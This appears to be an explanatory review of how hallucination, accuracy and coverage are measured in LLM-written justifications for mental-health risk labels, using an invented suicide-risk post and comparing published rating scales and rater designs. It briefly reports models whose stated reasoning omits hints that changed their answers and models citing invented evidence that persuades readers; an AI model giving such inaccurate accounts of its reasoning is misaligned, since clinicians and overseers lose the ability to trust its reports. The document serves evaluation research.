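# Measuring hallucination in LLM-written justifications for mental-health risk labels

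## What is an LLM-written justification for a mental-health risk label, and when does it hallucinate?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate a person's mental-health risk from a source text, which may be a social-media post, an interview transcript or a clinical note. It produces a risk label and a justification. The risk label is a category or score, such as a suicide risk level, "depression: yes", or a number for the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The justification, which papers in the field also call a rationale or an explanation, is a short text that gives reasons for the label.

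Older systems mostly produced only a label. *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan, 2024), a survey of the field, describes deep-learning models that detect disorders well but do not show how they decide, which is a problem when the result may influence a risk assessment or an intervention. Having the model write out its reasons seems an easy solution. *MentaLLaMA* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) defines this task formally. A sequence q holds the post and a question about it, and a sequence r holds the answer and the rationale. Training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log P(r_j | q, r_<j), where P is the probability of each word piece of r given q and the earlier pieces of r. This rewards the model for producing the expected wording, but the formula has no term for whether the statements in the rationale are true of the post.

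The following post is invented, and so are the four texts about it. Someone writes: "I haven't slept properly in weeks. Everyone would be better off without me. I'm not planning anything, I'm just tired." A clinical expert sums up the evidence in a reference justification, the text with which others can be compared: "The writer reports poor sleep and feels like a burden but denies any plan." Models then produce three justifications:

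- A: "The writer reports poor sleep and feels like a burden and describes a plan."
- B: "Insomnia and a belief that others would be better off without them point to risk; no plan is stated."
- C: "The writer reports poor sleep."

A states the opposite of the most important fact. B is correct, though most of its wording differs from the expert's. C is true but leaves out both the feeling of being a burden and the denial of a plan. A rater has to treat that omission differently from the false statement in A.

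### Quotations, free text and the choice of label

Some systems quote evidence from the source text, and others put it in their own words. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that required both. Research teams received the posts of 125 people from a Reddit forum about suicide, and each person's risk level. They had to use LLMs to highlight the phrases that supported the level and to summarize the evidence in at most 300 tokens (word pieces).

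Quotations are easier to check than free text, because a computer can search the post for them. Some of the LLMs in the competition returned phrases that the posts did not contain or corrected the writer's typing errors, and Chim and colleagues report that most teams added a step to match the output to the original text. Even an exact quotation can be misleading. "Planning anything" appears word for word in the invented post, but using it as evidence of risk reverses what the writer said. A search does not help much with free text, because a justification can accurately use words that are not in the post, as B does with "insomnia".

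It also matters who chose the label. In the competition, experts had assigned the risk levels beforehand. Jeon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) print the prompts for their entry in *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*. They gave the model the risk level, asked it to extract phrases from the post "without modification", and then asked it to summarize the evidence that the user was at that level of risk. They also told it to pick as many phrases as possible that relate to suicide "even a little". Even if the experts had misjudged a user's risk, these prompts would still have instructed the model to find support for their label.

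In other systems the model justifies its own label, even when that label is wrong. *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (2023) collected ChatGPT's explanations for posts it had misclassified as well as posts it had classified correctly. A label and its evidence can also each look plausible but not fit together. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that uses smaller classifiers and writes no prose. The system predicts one of four risk categories (Indicator, Ideation, Behavior or Attempt) and extracts supporting phrases from the post, but a rule deletes all the evidence when the predicted label is Indicator. In cross-validation on 1,635 posts, the system wrongly predicted Indicator 37 times, and each such error forces the evidence to "none", whatever the post contains.

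MentaLLaMA combines the two arrangements, because it explains labels that it predicts itself but learned to do so from explanations of labels fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues produced those training explanations by giving ChatGPT posts with labels from ten existing datasets. Some of ChatGPT's responses contradicted the given label. In one dataset, which had been labeled automatically, fewer than 70% of the responses agreed with the label, and domain experts had to check and rewrite the ones that didn't.

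### What counts as a hallucination

A claim is a single statement in a justification that a reader can check on its own. A hallucination is a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) sorts the false claims in clinical rationales by what each claim should have agreed with. A version of that scheme fits the invented post well. The last row below shows a different kind of error.

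| Error | What the claim has to agree with | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The post | "The writer describes a plan." |
| Unsupported addition | The post | "The writer has attempted suicide before." |
| False clinical knowledge | Established medical knowledge | "People who deny having a plan are never at risk." |
| Self-contradiction | The rest of the justification | "No plan is stated", then "the plan makes the risk acute" |
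| Wrong inference from a real quotation | Sound clinical judgement | "'I'm just tired' shows that the problem is purely physical." |

An unsupported addition might be true. The writer may have attempted suicide, but the model could not have inferred that from three sentences. Jang and colleagues group contradictions and additions as "contextual inconsistency", but their published rates count only contradictions. Readers comparing hallucination rates between papers should check whether the rates include additions, because leaving them out can make a model look much better.

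An addition and a fair paraphrase can be hard to tell apart. The post never uses the word "burden", but "Everyone would be better off without me" hardly means anything else. Raters in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) could mark a claim as directly mentioned by the patient, inferred, or not supported, and inferred claims counted as supported.

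False clinical claims need a separate rule. A strict reading of the definition of hallucination would count every general statement about mental illness as a hallucination, because people's posts don't explain psychiatry. A rater has to look beyond the post to judge these claims. A textbook can refute some of them, but nobody can check others, such as a made-up percentage of patients with a given symptom. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) found that a model explained its verdict on a medical claim using "gossypiasis", a digestive condition it had made up.

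A rater can sometimes find a self-contradiction by reading only the justification, but can also easily see one mistakenly. A careful justification may raise a possibility and then reject it, and Jang and colleagues concede that their method can count such a passage as a contradiction.

A justification can also quote a post accurately but draw the wrong inference from it. The words "I'm just tired" are in the post, so a justification that quotes them has invented nothing. It is still a mistake to conclude from them that the writer's trouble is purely physical, especially when the post also contains the sentence about being better off without them. Kaliosis and colleagues separated this error from hallucination by checking, for every claim an LLM made about an interview, whether the patient's language supported it and whether the inference was correct. The separation is worth the extra work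 because a single "accuracy" score wouldn't show which error a model is prone to. Anyone who rereads the post can catch an invented plan, but spotting a misreading of a real sentence may take clinical training.

### The two meanings of "faithful"

Papers often report hallucination under the term "faithfulness", which has two meanings. Jang and colleagues call a text faithful when it is true to what the model was given, which here is the post. In research on explainable AI, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

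A justification can be faithful in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model assigns a high risk label only because most posts from the same forum had that label in its training data, and then writes justification B. Everything in B is true of the post, but none of it affected the label. If the model instead misread "I'm not planning anything" as mentioning a plan, raised the label for that reason, and wrote A, then A is false about the post but may correctly explain why the model raised the label.

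Raters who see only the post and the justification can judge whether the justification is true to the post, but not whether it is true to the model's process, because neither text shows that process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers systems that explain their answers about images, likewise reports that studies with human participants capture how persuasive an explanation is but have great difficulty capturing whether it matches the model's reasoning.

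Researchers therefore test the process indirectly. One method is to plant a hint in the prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. The reasoning often omits the hint. According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), this happens even with models trained to reason at length before they answer, in cases where the hint clearly changed the answer. These tests are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. For now, it seems about right to say, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) does, that a plausible rationale shows that a model can write rationales, but that other evidence is needed to show that the model has explained its decision.

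"Faithfulness" can mean that a justification matches its source or that it reflects how the model reached its decision. Kaliosis and colleagues present their ratings under the title "Faithfulness of LLM Rationales", but their raters judged each claim against the patient's interview, and they note as a limitation that they do not address how the models arrive at their predictions. The second sense applies even less when the model is given a label to justify, because the model made no decision for the text to reflect.

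### A right label with an invented reason

A correct label doesn't guarantee that the model found the right evidence, as a case from the study by Hsu and colleagues shows. The study is about hate speech rather than mental health, but in both tasks a model reads a post and produces a label with a free-text justification. Hsu and colleagues had four openly available models label texts and explain each label in three sentences, written for one of four reading levels from sixth grade to college.

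One post told someone that they did not know what real communism was and called them a Nazi. OpenChat-3.5 correctly labeled the post "offensive". When asked to write for high-school readers, its justification was that the post used terms like "idiot" and "broken in your head" to insult someone's intelligence, but neither expression appears in the post. When asked to write for college readers, the model gave the same label and correctly cited the word "nazi". Changing the requested reading level was enough to change whether the justification was accurate.

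In another example from the same appendix, both the label and the justification were wrong. A post accused China's ruling party of being happy to kill freedom fighters and called for a Hong Kong human rights act to be passed. Mixtral, another of the four models, labelled the post offensive, with the justification that the user supported the party. The researchers picked these examples to show what can happen, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

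Checking a justification against its label would not have exposed the invented insults. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of check on their ChatGPT-written explanations by training a classifier to recover the label from the explanation alone. Its weighted F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100%) was above 93.5% on the test portion of every dataset, which shows that the explanations support their labels. But the classifier is not given the post, and an explanation that cites "idiot" supports the label "offensive" even if the word does not appear in the post.

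Human readers are not a dependable safeguard either, because their agreement with a label is weak evidence that it is right. Hsu and colleagues showed five annotators 200 justifications that two of the models wrote for a hate-speech task. The models were right only about half the time on that task, but the annotators agreed with their labels in 78.3% of cases after reading the justifications. The persuasive text may not account for the whole gap between agreement and accuracy, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech and the study had no comparison group that saw the labels without the justifications.

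The stated reasons often matter most to a clinician. Chim and colleagues say the purpose of the task is to help people understand why someone's text was flagged, so that they can evaluate the case and intervene. They told teams to consider, among other points, whether the person has a concrete plan and access to means. A clinician who believes justification A may therefore treat a tired and unhappy person as someone in immediate danger, even if the risk label was correct. This is why Jang and colleagues regard an unsupported claim in a rationale as a harm in its own right. They add that omission carries the opposite danger. For example, a clinician who reads only C learns only about a sleep problem. Anyone can catch the error in A within seconds by reading the post, but the usual argument for automating this work, which Yang and colleagues also make, is that there are far too many posts for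 people to read.

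## What do ratings of accuracy, coverage and hallucination measure?

A justification can get something wrong, leave something out or make something up. These faults overlap, but a rater can count them separately. The rater splits the justification into claims, lists the pieces of evidence that an expert considers relevant to the label, and works out three proportions:

- Accuracy = correct claims / all claims
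- Coverage = expert evidence points that the justification mentions / all expert evidence points
- Hallucination = claims that the source text contradicts or does not support / all claims

Accuracy in this sense is close to what computer scientists call precision, and coverage is close to recall.

A search of preprints and the wider web, but not the medical database PubMed, found no study in which experts rated mental-health justifications using exactly the terms "accuracy", "coverage" and "hallucination". The PTSD study by Kaliosis and colleagues comes close, because its raters checked whether the interview supported each claim and whether the inference was correct. Other researchers have used "reliability", "completeness", "professionality" and "relevance", and the same word can mean different things in different papers. Accuracy, coverage and hallucination are three categories for organizing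 these scales.

### Scoring the invented post

The expert's reference justification for the invented post contains three pieces of evidence: the writer sleeps badly, feels like a burden and denies having a plan. The scores below compare the three generated justifications with that list.

| Justification | Accuracy | Coverage | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor sleep, feels like a burden, describes a plan | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
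| B: insomnia, others better off without them, no plan stated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: poor sleep | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Two of A's three claims are correct. A also loses a point for coverage because it says there is a plan, so a rater can't credit it with reporting the denial of one. B scores well on every measure.

C has the same accuracy and hallucination scores as B, although it mentions only sleep. Short, cautious justifications will often get perfect scores on these two ratings, since every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. A developer who reported only accuracy and hallucination could improve both by training a model to say less. "This post is concerning" arguably contains no claim a rater could check, so both proportions become 0/0.

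Coverage does not fall when a justification adds an unsupported claim. If B also included "The writer has attempted suicide before", its coverage would still be 1, but its accuracy would fall to 3/4 and its hallucination score would rise to 1/4.

*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of chatbot replies, also reports separate rates for hallucination and omission across 2,075 cases and fits a separate statistical model to predict each. Longer prompts were associated with a higher predicted risk of both. A topic of crisis or suicidality contributed to the predicted risk of omission, which a single count of errors might have concealed. However, topic made no clear difference in a comparison of failures with matched controls.

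In the table, accuracy and hallucination always add up to 1, so one of them may seem unnecessary. They come apart when a model draws a bad inference from real evidence. Suppose a fourth justification reads: "The writer reports poor sleep, and 'I'm just tired' shows that the problem is purely physical." Its first claim is right. Its second misreads words that are in the post, so accuracy is 1/2 and hallucination is 0. If raters count every hallucination as an incorrect claim, then

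1 − accuracy − hallucination = share of claims whose only fault is clinical.

That share is 0 for A and 1/2 for the fourth justification. A method that reduces invention may not reduce this share. For example, *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media* (2023) tries to reduce hallucination by making models explain their decisions with fragments of the post, but a model can still pick the wrong fragment.

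These fractions are less objective than they look because they depend on the judgment of raters and experts. B's "no plan is stated" is weaker than the expert's "denies any plan", so a strict rater might score B's coverage as only 2/3. If a rater counts "poor sleep and feels like a burden" in A as one claim instead of two, A's accuracy falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and its hallucination score rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the text is the same. A second expert might add exhaustion to the list of evidence, and B would then no longer have full coverage.

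The formulas also give every claim the same weight, so an invented bad night's sleep affects the scores as much as an invented suicide plan. Padding makes this worse. If A contained seven more true but trivial details, its hallucination score would drop from 1/3 to 1/10, but the clinician would still read about a plan that doesn't exist. It therefore helps to report the share of justifications with at least one hallucination, because adding true details doesn't lower it.

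A justification can get perfect scores on all three ratings without being useful. A model could copy out the entire post and score 1 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 0 for hallucination, but this would save the clinician no time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness as a separate quality called utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal such as making a more accurate decision.

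### The wording of published scales

In most studies, raters read the whole justification and score it on each of several qualities instead of counting its claims. This is quicker, but each rater must decide how much one error matters compared with another.

Two sets of scales from overlapping research teams have been influential. *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* used fluency, reliability and completeness. Yang and colleagues then used consistency, reliability and professionality for MentaLLaMA. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained small models on the justifications of larger ones, used the second set with some changes of wording in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*. In *Generating Medically-Informed Explanations for Depression Detection using LLMs*, Chen and Lin (2025) wrote their own three questions for a depression detector called LLM-MTD.

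Two studies of other kinds of text are useful for comparison. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling* (Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), clinicians rated summaries of counselling sessions, using a separate scale for hallucination. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which is general research on explanations, annotators rated words that a model had highlighted in possible hate speech.

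| Study | Scale | What the raters judged | Closest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* | Fluency, 0–3 | Coherence, readability and grammar | None |
| | Reliability, 0–3 | From unreliable or inconsistent information to completely reliable information | Accuracy and hallucination merged |
| | Completeness, 0–3 | From omitting significant information to complete coverage of the post | Coverage |
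| Yang and colleagues; Song and colleagues | Consistency, 0–3 | Whether the text supports the label and reads well | None |
| | Reliability, 0–3 | From false information such as "non-existent symptoms" to complete reliability or trustworthiness | Accuracy and hallucination merged |
| | Professionality, 0–3 | From no evidence, or missing critical symptoms, to all supportive evidence in the post | Coverage |
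| Chen and Lin | Relevance, 1–5 | Whether the text accurately reflects the post and its possible connection to depression | Accuracy about the post |
| | Completeness, 1–5 | Whether it gives "sufficient justification" based on medical knowledge | Coverage, loosely |
| | Medical accuracy, 1–5 | Whether it fits established criteria or symptoms of depression | Accuracy of clinical knowledge |
| Adhikary and colleagues (session summaries) | Hallucination, 0–2 | 0 = too much, 1 = barely observed, 2 = none | Hallucination, reversed |
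| *Disagreeing Rationales* (highlighted words) | Plausibility, 1–5 | Whether a human would have selected similar words | Accuracy and coverage merged |

"Completeness" means different things in different papers. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis*, a complete explanation covers the post, including its emotional cues, whereas for Chen and Lin it gives enough medical reason for the label. A justification could meet Chen and Lin's definition by citing two strong symptoms, without covering the rest of a long post.

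Their "medical accuracy" rating could mislead a reader even more. Justification A might get full marks for it, because a specific plan for suicide is among the criteria for major depression in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. A's statement fits the criteria but is false about this writer. Raters could penalise it under "relevance", which includes whether the explanation accurately reflects the post. But a low relevance score might also mean that the explanation was off topic, and Chen and Lin had no separate item for hallucination.

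"Professionality" is mainly a measure of coverage, although the name suggests tone. Yang and colleagues gave raters a list of depressive symptoms that experts had drawn up with the help of the PHQ-9, a common nine-question depression questionnaire, and sorted by how critical each symptom is. Thoughts of being better off dead come first, followed by thoughts of self-harm, low mood and guilt. Tiredness, poor appetite and bad sleep are further down. Omitting a critical symptom lowers a justification's rating more than omitting a minor one, which avoids the simple formula's equal weighting of symptoms.

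The instructions still leave some cases unclear. C mentions sleep but omits the feeling that others would be better off without the writer. If a rater treats that feeling as a critical symptom, C qualifies for a 0 because a symptom "with high criticality" is missing, but it also seems to qualify for a 1, the score for a little evidence with more critical symptoms missing. A justification could also omit the denial of a plan and still get a 3 for including "all related supportive evidence", because the denial isn't a symptom and doesn't support a finding of depression. This may be acceptable for a depression label, but evidence against danger is important when the label is a level of suicide risk. The checklist also doesn't quite suit some of the other tasks in the MentaLLaMA data, such as deciding whether school or money is causing someone's stress.

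The reference that raters use can also affect their scores. Raters in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis* used the original post as the correct reference. For MentaLLaMA, the reference was an explanation written by an expert, though raters were also told to judge reliability against the post. A rater who relied too heavily on the expert's explanation could mistake a true detail for an invention because the expert hadn't mentioned it.

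### What merged scales hide

Every "reliability" scale in the table combines accuracy and hallucination in one score. In the ratings of MentaLLaMA's explanations, a 0 meant "factual hallucination" and a 1 meant "wrong reasoning based on facts", so the scale at least separates invented facts from bad inference. Song and colleagues present their criteria as those of Yang and colleagues, but they describe a 1 as a partially trustworthy explanation that includes material "not based on facts". This affects any comparison of the two sets of scores, because a 1 indicates a reasoning error in the MentaLLaMA ratings and something closer to hallucination in Song and colleagues' ratings.

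Averages lose still more. In Song and colleagues' study, two experts rated 30 justifications from each model, and one of the models had an average reliability of 2.27. Suppose for simplicity that the experts agreed on every score. These two sets of ratings would both give that average:

| Reliability score | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 3: completely trustworthy | 8 | 22 |
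| 2: minor misinformation or incorrect explanations | 22 | 1 |
| 1: includes explanations not based on facts | 0 | 0 |
| 0: false information, such as non-existent symptoms | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 2.27 | 2.27 |

In the first case, no justification is completely untrustworthy, but most contain a small error. In the second, most are flawless, but almost a quarter contain serious falsehoods. A clinic would probably want to treat those two models very differently, but it can't tell from the average which one it has. A rating of 2 also doesn't show whether the model invented something, since "minor misinformation" could be a small invention or a small misreading.

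Combining accuracy and coverage in one rating creates a different gap, because some rationales fit none of the categories. *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models* (2023) is about detecting cognitive distortions, which are biased patterns of thinking, in patients' speech. Experts could rate a model's rationale as comprehensive (correct and comprehensive), partially good (reasonable but not comprehensive) or invalid (not reasonable). C is partially good. A mentions sleep, burden and planning, but gets planning backwards. It isn't correct enough for the top category, and the middle one is for rationales whose only fault is leaving something out. "Invalid" seems harsh for a text that is two-thirds right, though it may be the safest choice when the error is about planning. Two experts could reasonably rate A differently, more because of the form than because of the post.

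A merged scale can also combine accuracy about the source text with accuracy about the label. *CARE* (2026) concerns clients' ratings of their relationship with a counsellor, and human experts wrote its rationales. Raters scored "faithfulness" by how accurately a rationale reflected both the conversation and the client's actual rating. The two are usually consistent, but a client may give a counsellor a poor rating after a conversation that seems warm and friendly. A rationale might then be able to reflect one accurately only by reflecting the other less accurately.

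Adding an "overall" score doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues defined theirs by combining the other three scores, but their rules don't cover every combination and sometimes overlap. An explanation that gets 2 for each of consistency, reliability and professionality doesn't meet the conditions for any overall score. One that gets 3, 3 and 1 meets the conditions for both a 1 and a 2. The raters presumably used common sense in such cases, but a reader can't tell from the overall score what was wrong with an explanation.

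Some researchers rate different faults separately. In *coTherapist* (2026), experts scored a chatbot's answers to questions about mental health care from 1 to 5 for accuracy and, separately, for comprehensiveness. These scores would distinguish A from C, but not an invented fact from a misinterpreted one.

### Direction and averages

A higher hallucination score is worse when it gives the proportion of claims that are hallucinated, but better on the scale that Adhikary and colleagues used, where 2 means that the rater saw no hallucination. They scored it this way to match the six other qualities that the same experts rated from 0 to 2, with higher always better. One of those qualities was "burden", the effort of understanding the summary, so a high burden score means that a summary was easy to read. The "complexity" score in *Disagreeing Rationales* can be misread in the same way, because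 annotators rated it from 1 for worst to 5 for best. Someone who copies numbers from several papers into one table can easily make the best model look like the worst. Labelling the column "freedom from hallucination", or stating what the end points mean, prevents this.

Averaging such scores is also a problem because it treats the steps between them as equal. The scores are ordinal, so they give the order of the categories but not the distance between them. On the reliability scale, the step from 0 to 1 may be the difference between invented symptoms and bad reasoning about real ones, while the step from 2 to 3 may only remove a trivial slip.

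The spacing between the scores assigned to the hallucination categories can change which model ranks first. Adhikary and colleagues reported how often the experts chose each category, so readers can try different spacings. The summaries came from MentaLLaMA and from MentalBART, a smaller model trained on the same mental-health data.

| | MentaLLaMA | MentalBART |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 77.7% | 76.2% |
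| Barely observed | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Too much | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Average if the categories count 2, 1 and 0 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Average if they count 2, 0.5 and 0 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

MentalBART has the better average hallucination score with the original numbers, but MentaLLaMA has the better one if a slight hallucination is scored as somewhat worse. The differences are too small to justify choosing one model over the other. The experts' judgements don't establish that "barely observed" lies exactly halfway between none and too much, so neither average is better justified. The percentages are more informative because they show that MentaLLaMA's justifications were slightly more often free of hallucination and also slightly more often had too much of it.

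*MLlm-DR* (2025) reports the quality of rationales for depression scores as the share that received each rating, rather than as an average. Three assessors rated each rationale 3, 2 or 1, and its final rating was the majority vote, or the median if there was a tie. The assessors "fully agreed" with 77% of the rationales on one dataset and 64% on another. These percentages are easy to interpret, but the assessors used only one scale, so the percentages don't show whether the other rationales fell short of full agreement because of an invented symptom, a missing one or a poor inference.

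## Who does the rating, and how is the exercise set up?

Scores on these scales also depend on who the raters are and what they know when they rate. For example, a rater who has seen the correct diagnosis may judge a justification more generously than one who hasn't.

### Who counts as an expert

Papers use the word "expert" for people with very different training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate chatbot replies. *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* had three PhD students score each explanation and a "domain expert" examine the scores. Its domain experts were also PhD students, in quantitative psychology. Chen and Lin used three annotators with a background in psychology. The assessors for *MLlm-DR* had backgrounds related to mental health and training from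 physicians.

How much the raters' clinical training matters depends on what they are asked to check. Anyone can spot an invented plan, but recognizing a misreading of "I'm just tired" may take clinical training. A study could therefore have students check for invented details and reserve clinicians for checking interpretations.

Another weakness of lay readers is that a fluent explanation can persuade them. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes an experiment in which lay people made diagnoses from images with the help of AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer, but by 21.1% if they also saw an LLM's explanation. The participants were not checking the explanations for errors, so this is only indirect evidence that lay people would make poor raters.

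Having clinicians rate explanations doesn't help measure hallucination if they are asked the wrong question. For *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that predicts psychosis risk from interviews, 28 clinical experts compared formats for explaining the prediction and strongly preferred those built around clinical concepts, especially a mix of graph and text. Their preferences are useful to a designer but don't establish whether the explanations are accurate, since a clinician can prefer a format whose contents are false.

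### Number of raters and training

With a single rater, one person's slips and habits go straight into the result. Three raters are common, partly because two of them can outvote the third. Averaging also helps, and a standard formula shows how much. If r is the reliability of one rater (roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts), then the reliability of the average of k raters is

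kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Jafari and colleagues found an overall r of only 0.27. Averaging three raters' scores raises reliability to about 0.52, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.79. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, found similar r values of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of its five scales. Between 8 and 10 experts rated each transcript, so by the formula their average scores have a reliability of 0.67 to 0.78. On the fifth scale r was 0.03, and reaching 0.7 would take about 75 experts, so it makes more sense to change the question than to recruit more raters.

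Training is meant to raise r itself. Jafari and colleagues held a 90-minute session in which the psychiatrists went through the scales, discussed what each score meant, and rated practice examples from outside the study. Their agreement was still poor. After interviewing the psychiatrists, the researchers concluded that they had understood the instructions but held different views of good care, which a longer session might not have changed.

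Kaliosis and colleagues gave much more practice to two raters who estimated PTSD severity, a separate task from checking the model's claims. These raters first scored 70 interviews and learned the patient's own questionnaire score after each one. During the main task they met after every 50 transcripts to discuss discrepancies, because raters' standards can drift, but they did not change scores they had already given. Changing them would have inflated the measured agreement. Training people this way to rate justifications would be harder, because no questionnaire gives the right score, so someone would first have to write an agreed answer for each practice example.

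A trial can also show that a question doesn't work. Kaliosis and colleagues asked the people who checked claims whether the model had over- or underestimated severity, then dropped the question from the analysis because their answers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

### Blinding and the true label

Raters who know which model wrote a text may favour the famous one, or their own. Jafari and colleagues prevented this by hiding the models' names. The psychiatrists in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) didn't know which model had written each answer, but they did know that all the answers came from LLMs. Hiding the names protects a comparison between models, but knowing that the answers came from LLMs may still lower all the scores, because some psychiatrists mark a text down when they believe AI wrote it.

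Raters can sometimes tell from an explanation's style which system wrote it. Chen and Lin compared their model's explanations with those of a rule-based system that listed depression-related keywords and a sentiment score, so removing the names could hardly have hidden which was which.

It is harder to decide whether to show raters the true label. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), eight speech-language pathologists rated an LLM's explanations for ten speech samples after receiving the transcript, the patient's cognitive test score and the diagnosis. This information helps a rater notice an explanation that supports the wrong diagnosis. But it also risks hindsight bias, because an ordinary hesitation can look like a symptom to someone who already knows the speaker has dementia.

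The label given to raters as correct may be wrong. Three of the ten datasets that Yang and colleagues used for MentaLLaMA had weakly supervised labels, which came from indirect signals such as the forum where a post appeared, rather than from people who had judged each post. A rater who trusts a wrong label may penalise a justification that correctly contradicts it.

Even when the true label is hidden, raters form their own opinion of the case, which can affect their ratings. The top mark in *MLlm-DR* meant that the expert would have made the same assessment, so an expert who would have chosen a different depression score couldn't give the rationale full marks, however accurately it described the interview.

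Kaliosis and colleagues avoided much of this. Their raters saw the transcript and the model's predicted score, and were told to judge whether the rationale supported that score, not whether the score was correct. This seems the best of the arrangements, though seeing any score may still influence a rater. Separately asking raters whether they agree with the label would show how often the two judgements differ.

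### Whole justifications or single claims

When raters score a whole justification at once, their overall impression can dominate their scores. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to rate separately how severe any harm from a reply would be and how likely it was, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. If a justification contains one invented suicide attempt among six accurate sentences, a rater might lower the overall score only slightly or not notice the error.

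Rating each claim forces the rater to look at every statement, but the text has to be split into claims first, and that step can introduce errors. Kaliosis and colleagues had GPT-5 split the text, with instructions to keep the original wording, leave out the final score and try to produce no more than eight claims. One example answer in their prompt combines at least three statements in a single "claim", which says that the person shows no explicit PTSD symptoms but mentions memory and concentration problems that could be related to PTSD. If the patient had described nightmares, the first statement would be false and the second could still be true, but the rater would have to give one verdict on both.

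Checking claims also can't reveal omissions like those in justification C, so raters still need a list of the evidence in the post to measure coverage.

### PIFU, a protocol without results

Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang, in *PIFU*, describe one of the more ambitious designs. Twelve clinicians, including certified psychologists and psychiatrists, are to rate 200 explanations of depression and anxiety labels for posts from Reddit and Twitter. Each post has two explanations. The clinicians score three qualities from 1 to 5:

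- Consistency: whether the clues and analysis match the post.
- Reliability: whether the evidence for the label is trustworthy.
- Professionalism: whether the evidence is rational from a psychological point of view.

They also write up to 100 words of feedback on each explanation. The plan is then to combine the scores into measures of plausibility and informativeness, and to add the similarity between the feedback and the explanation to get a measure of utility.

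Priyadarshana and colleagues report no ratings, so there are no findings about the quality of the explanations. They had also not yet checked agreement between the clinicians. The twelve clinicians are so far only part of a plan, though they are sometimes the most impressive detail in summaries of this work.

A pilot round could catch two problems with the sample form. The form has columns for the post, the explanation and the scores, but none for the label. One sample post reads "my biggest problem be overthinking everything", and the first explanation links overthinking to both anxiety disorders and major depression. A clinician judging whether the evidence supports the label would have to guess the label. The second explanation refers to the writer's "repeated emphasis" on overthinking, which the post mentions once. This is a small hallucination, and none of the three scales is specifically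 for hallucinations, so one clinician might take a point off consistency, another might take it off reliability, and a third might deduct nothing.

The plausibility formula has a more basic problem. It divides a combination of the reliability and professionalism scores by the sum of their products, and then by the number of explanations. The paper doesn't define the symbol for the combination. If it means addition, better explanations would look worse. Two explanations with top marks on everything would get a plausibility of 0.2, while two with the lowest marks would get 1.

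The 200 explanations are also a favourable selection, because several LLMs write explanations for each post and a ranking method keeps the best two. Ratings of these explanations would describe the models' output after filtering rather than their usual output.

### Choosing which justifications to rate

Chen and Lin's evaluation of LLM-MTD shows how selection can hide the most dangerous cases. LLM-MTD is trained to detect depression in Reddit posts and to explain its positive classifications. Training minimises λ × (classification error) + (1 − λ) × (explanation error), where λ sets the balance between the two tasks. Three annotators then scored explanations for 100 posts on a scale of 1 to 5.

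| | Relevance | Completeness | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| LLM-MTD | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

These are good scores, but Chen and Lin drew all 100 posts from those that the model had correctly classified as showing depression, so the ratings don't cover justifications for wrong labels. In the paper's table of correct and incorrect predictions, 35 of the 190 posts that the model flagged are false alarms. For these posts, 18% of those flagged, the model's explanation supports a depression label that contradicts the label in the data. (This is inconsistent with the 87% precision in the main results, which implies 13%.) The explanations for false alarms were not rated, but if they had averaged 2 for medical accuracy, the score for all the flagged posts would be about 4.1 instead of 4.6.

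The model also missed 45 posts with a depression label. It writes no explanation when it classifies a post as negative, so rating the explanations could not show why it missed them.

*Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis* handles this better, with 121 posts that ChatGPT had classified correctly and a separate set of 42 that it had misclassified. Keeping the sets apart matters because the researchers chose the mix of 121 and 42, so it doesn't reflect how often ChatGPT errs. The 121 were also probably easier than average, since a second, weaker model had to classify them correctly too.

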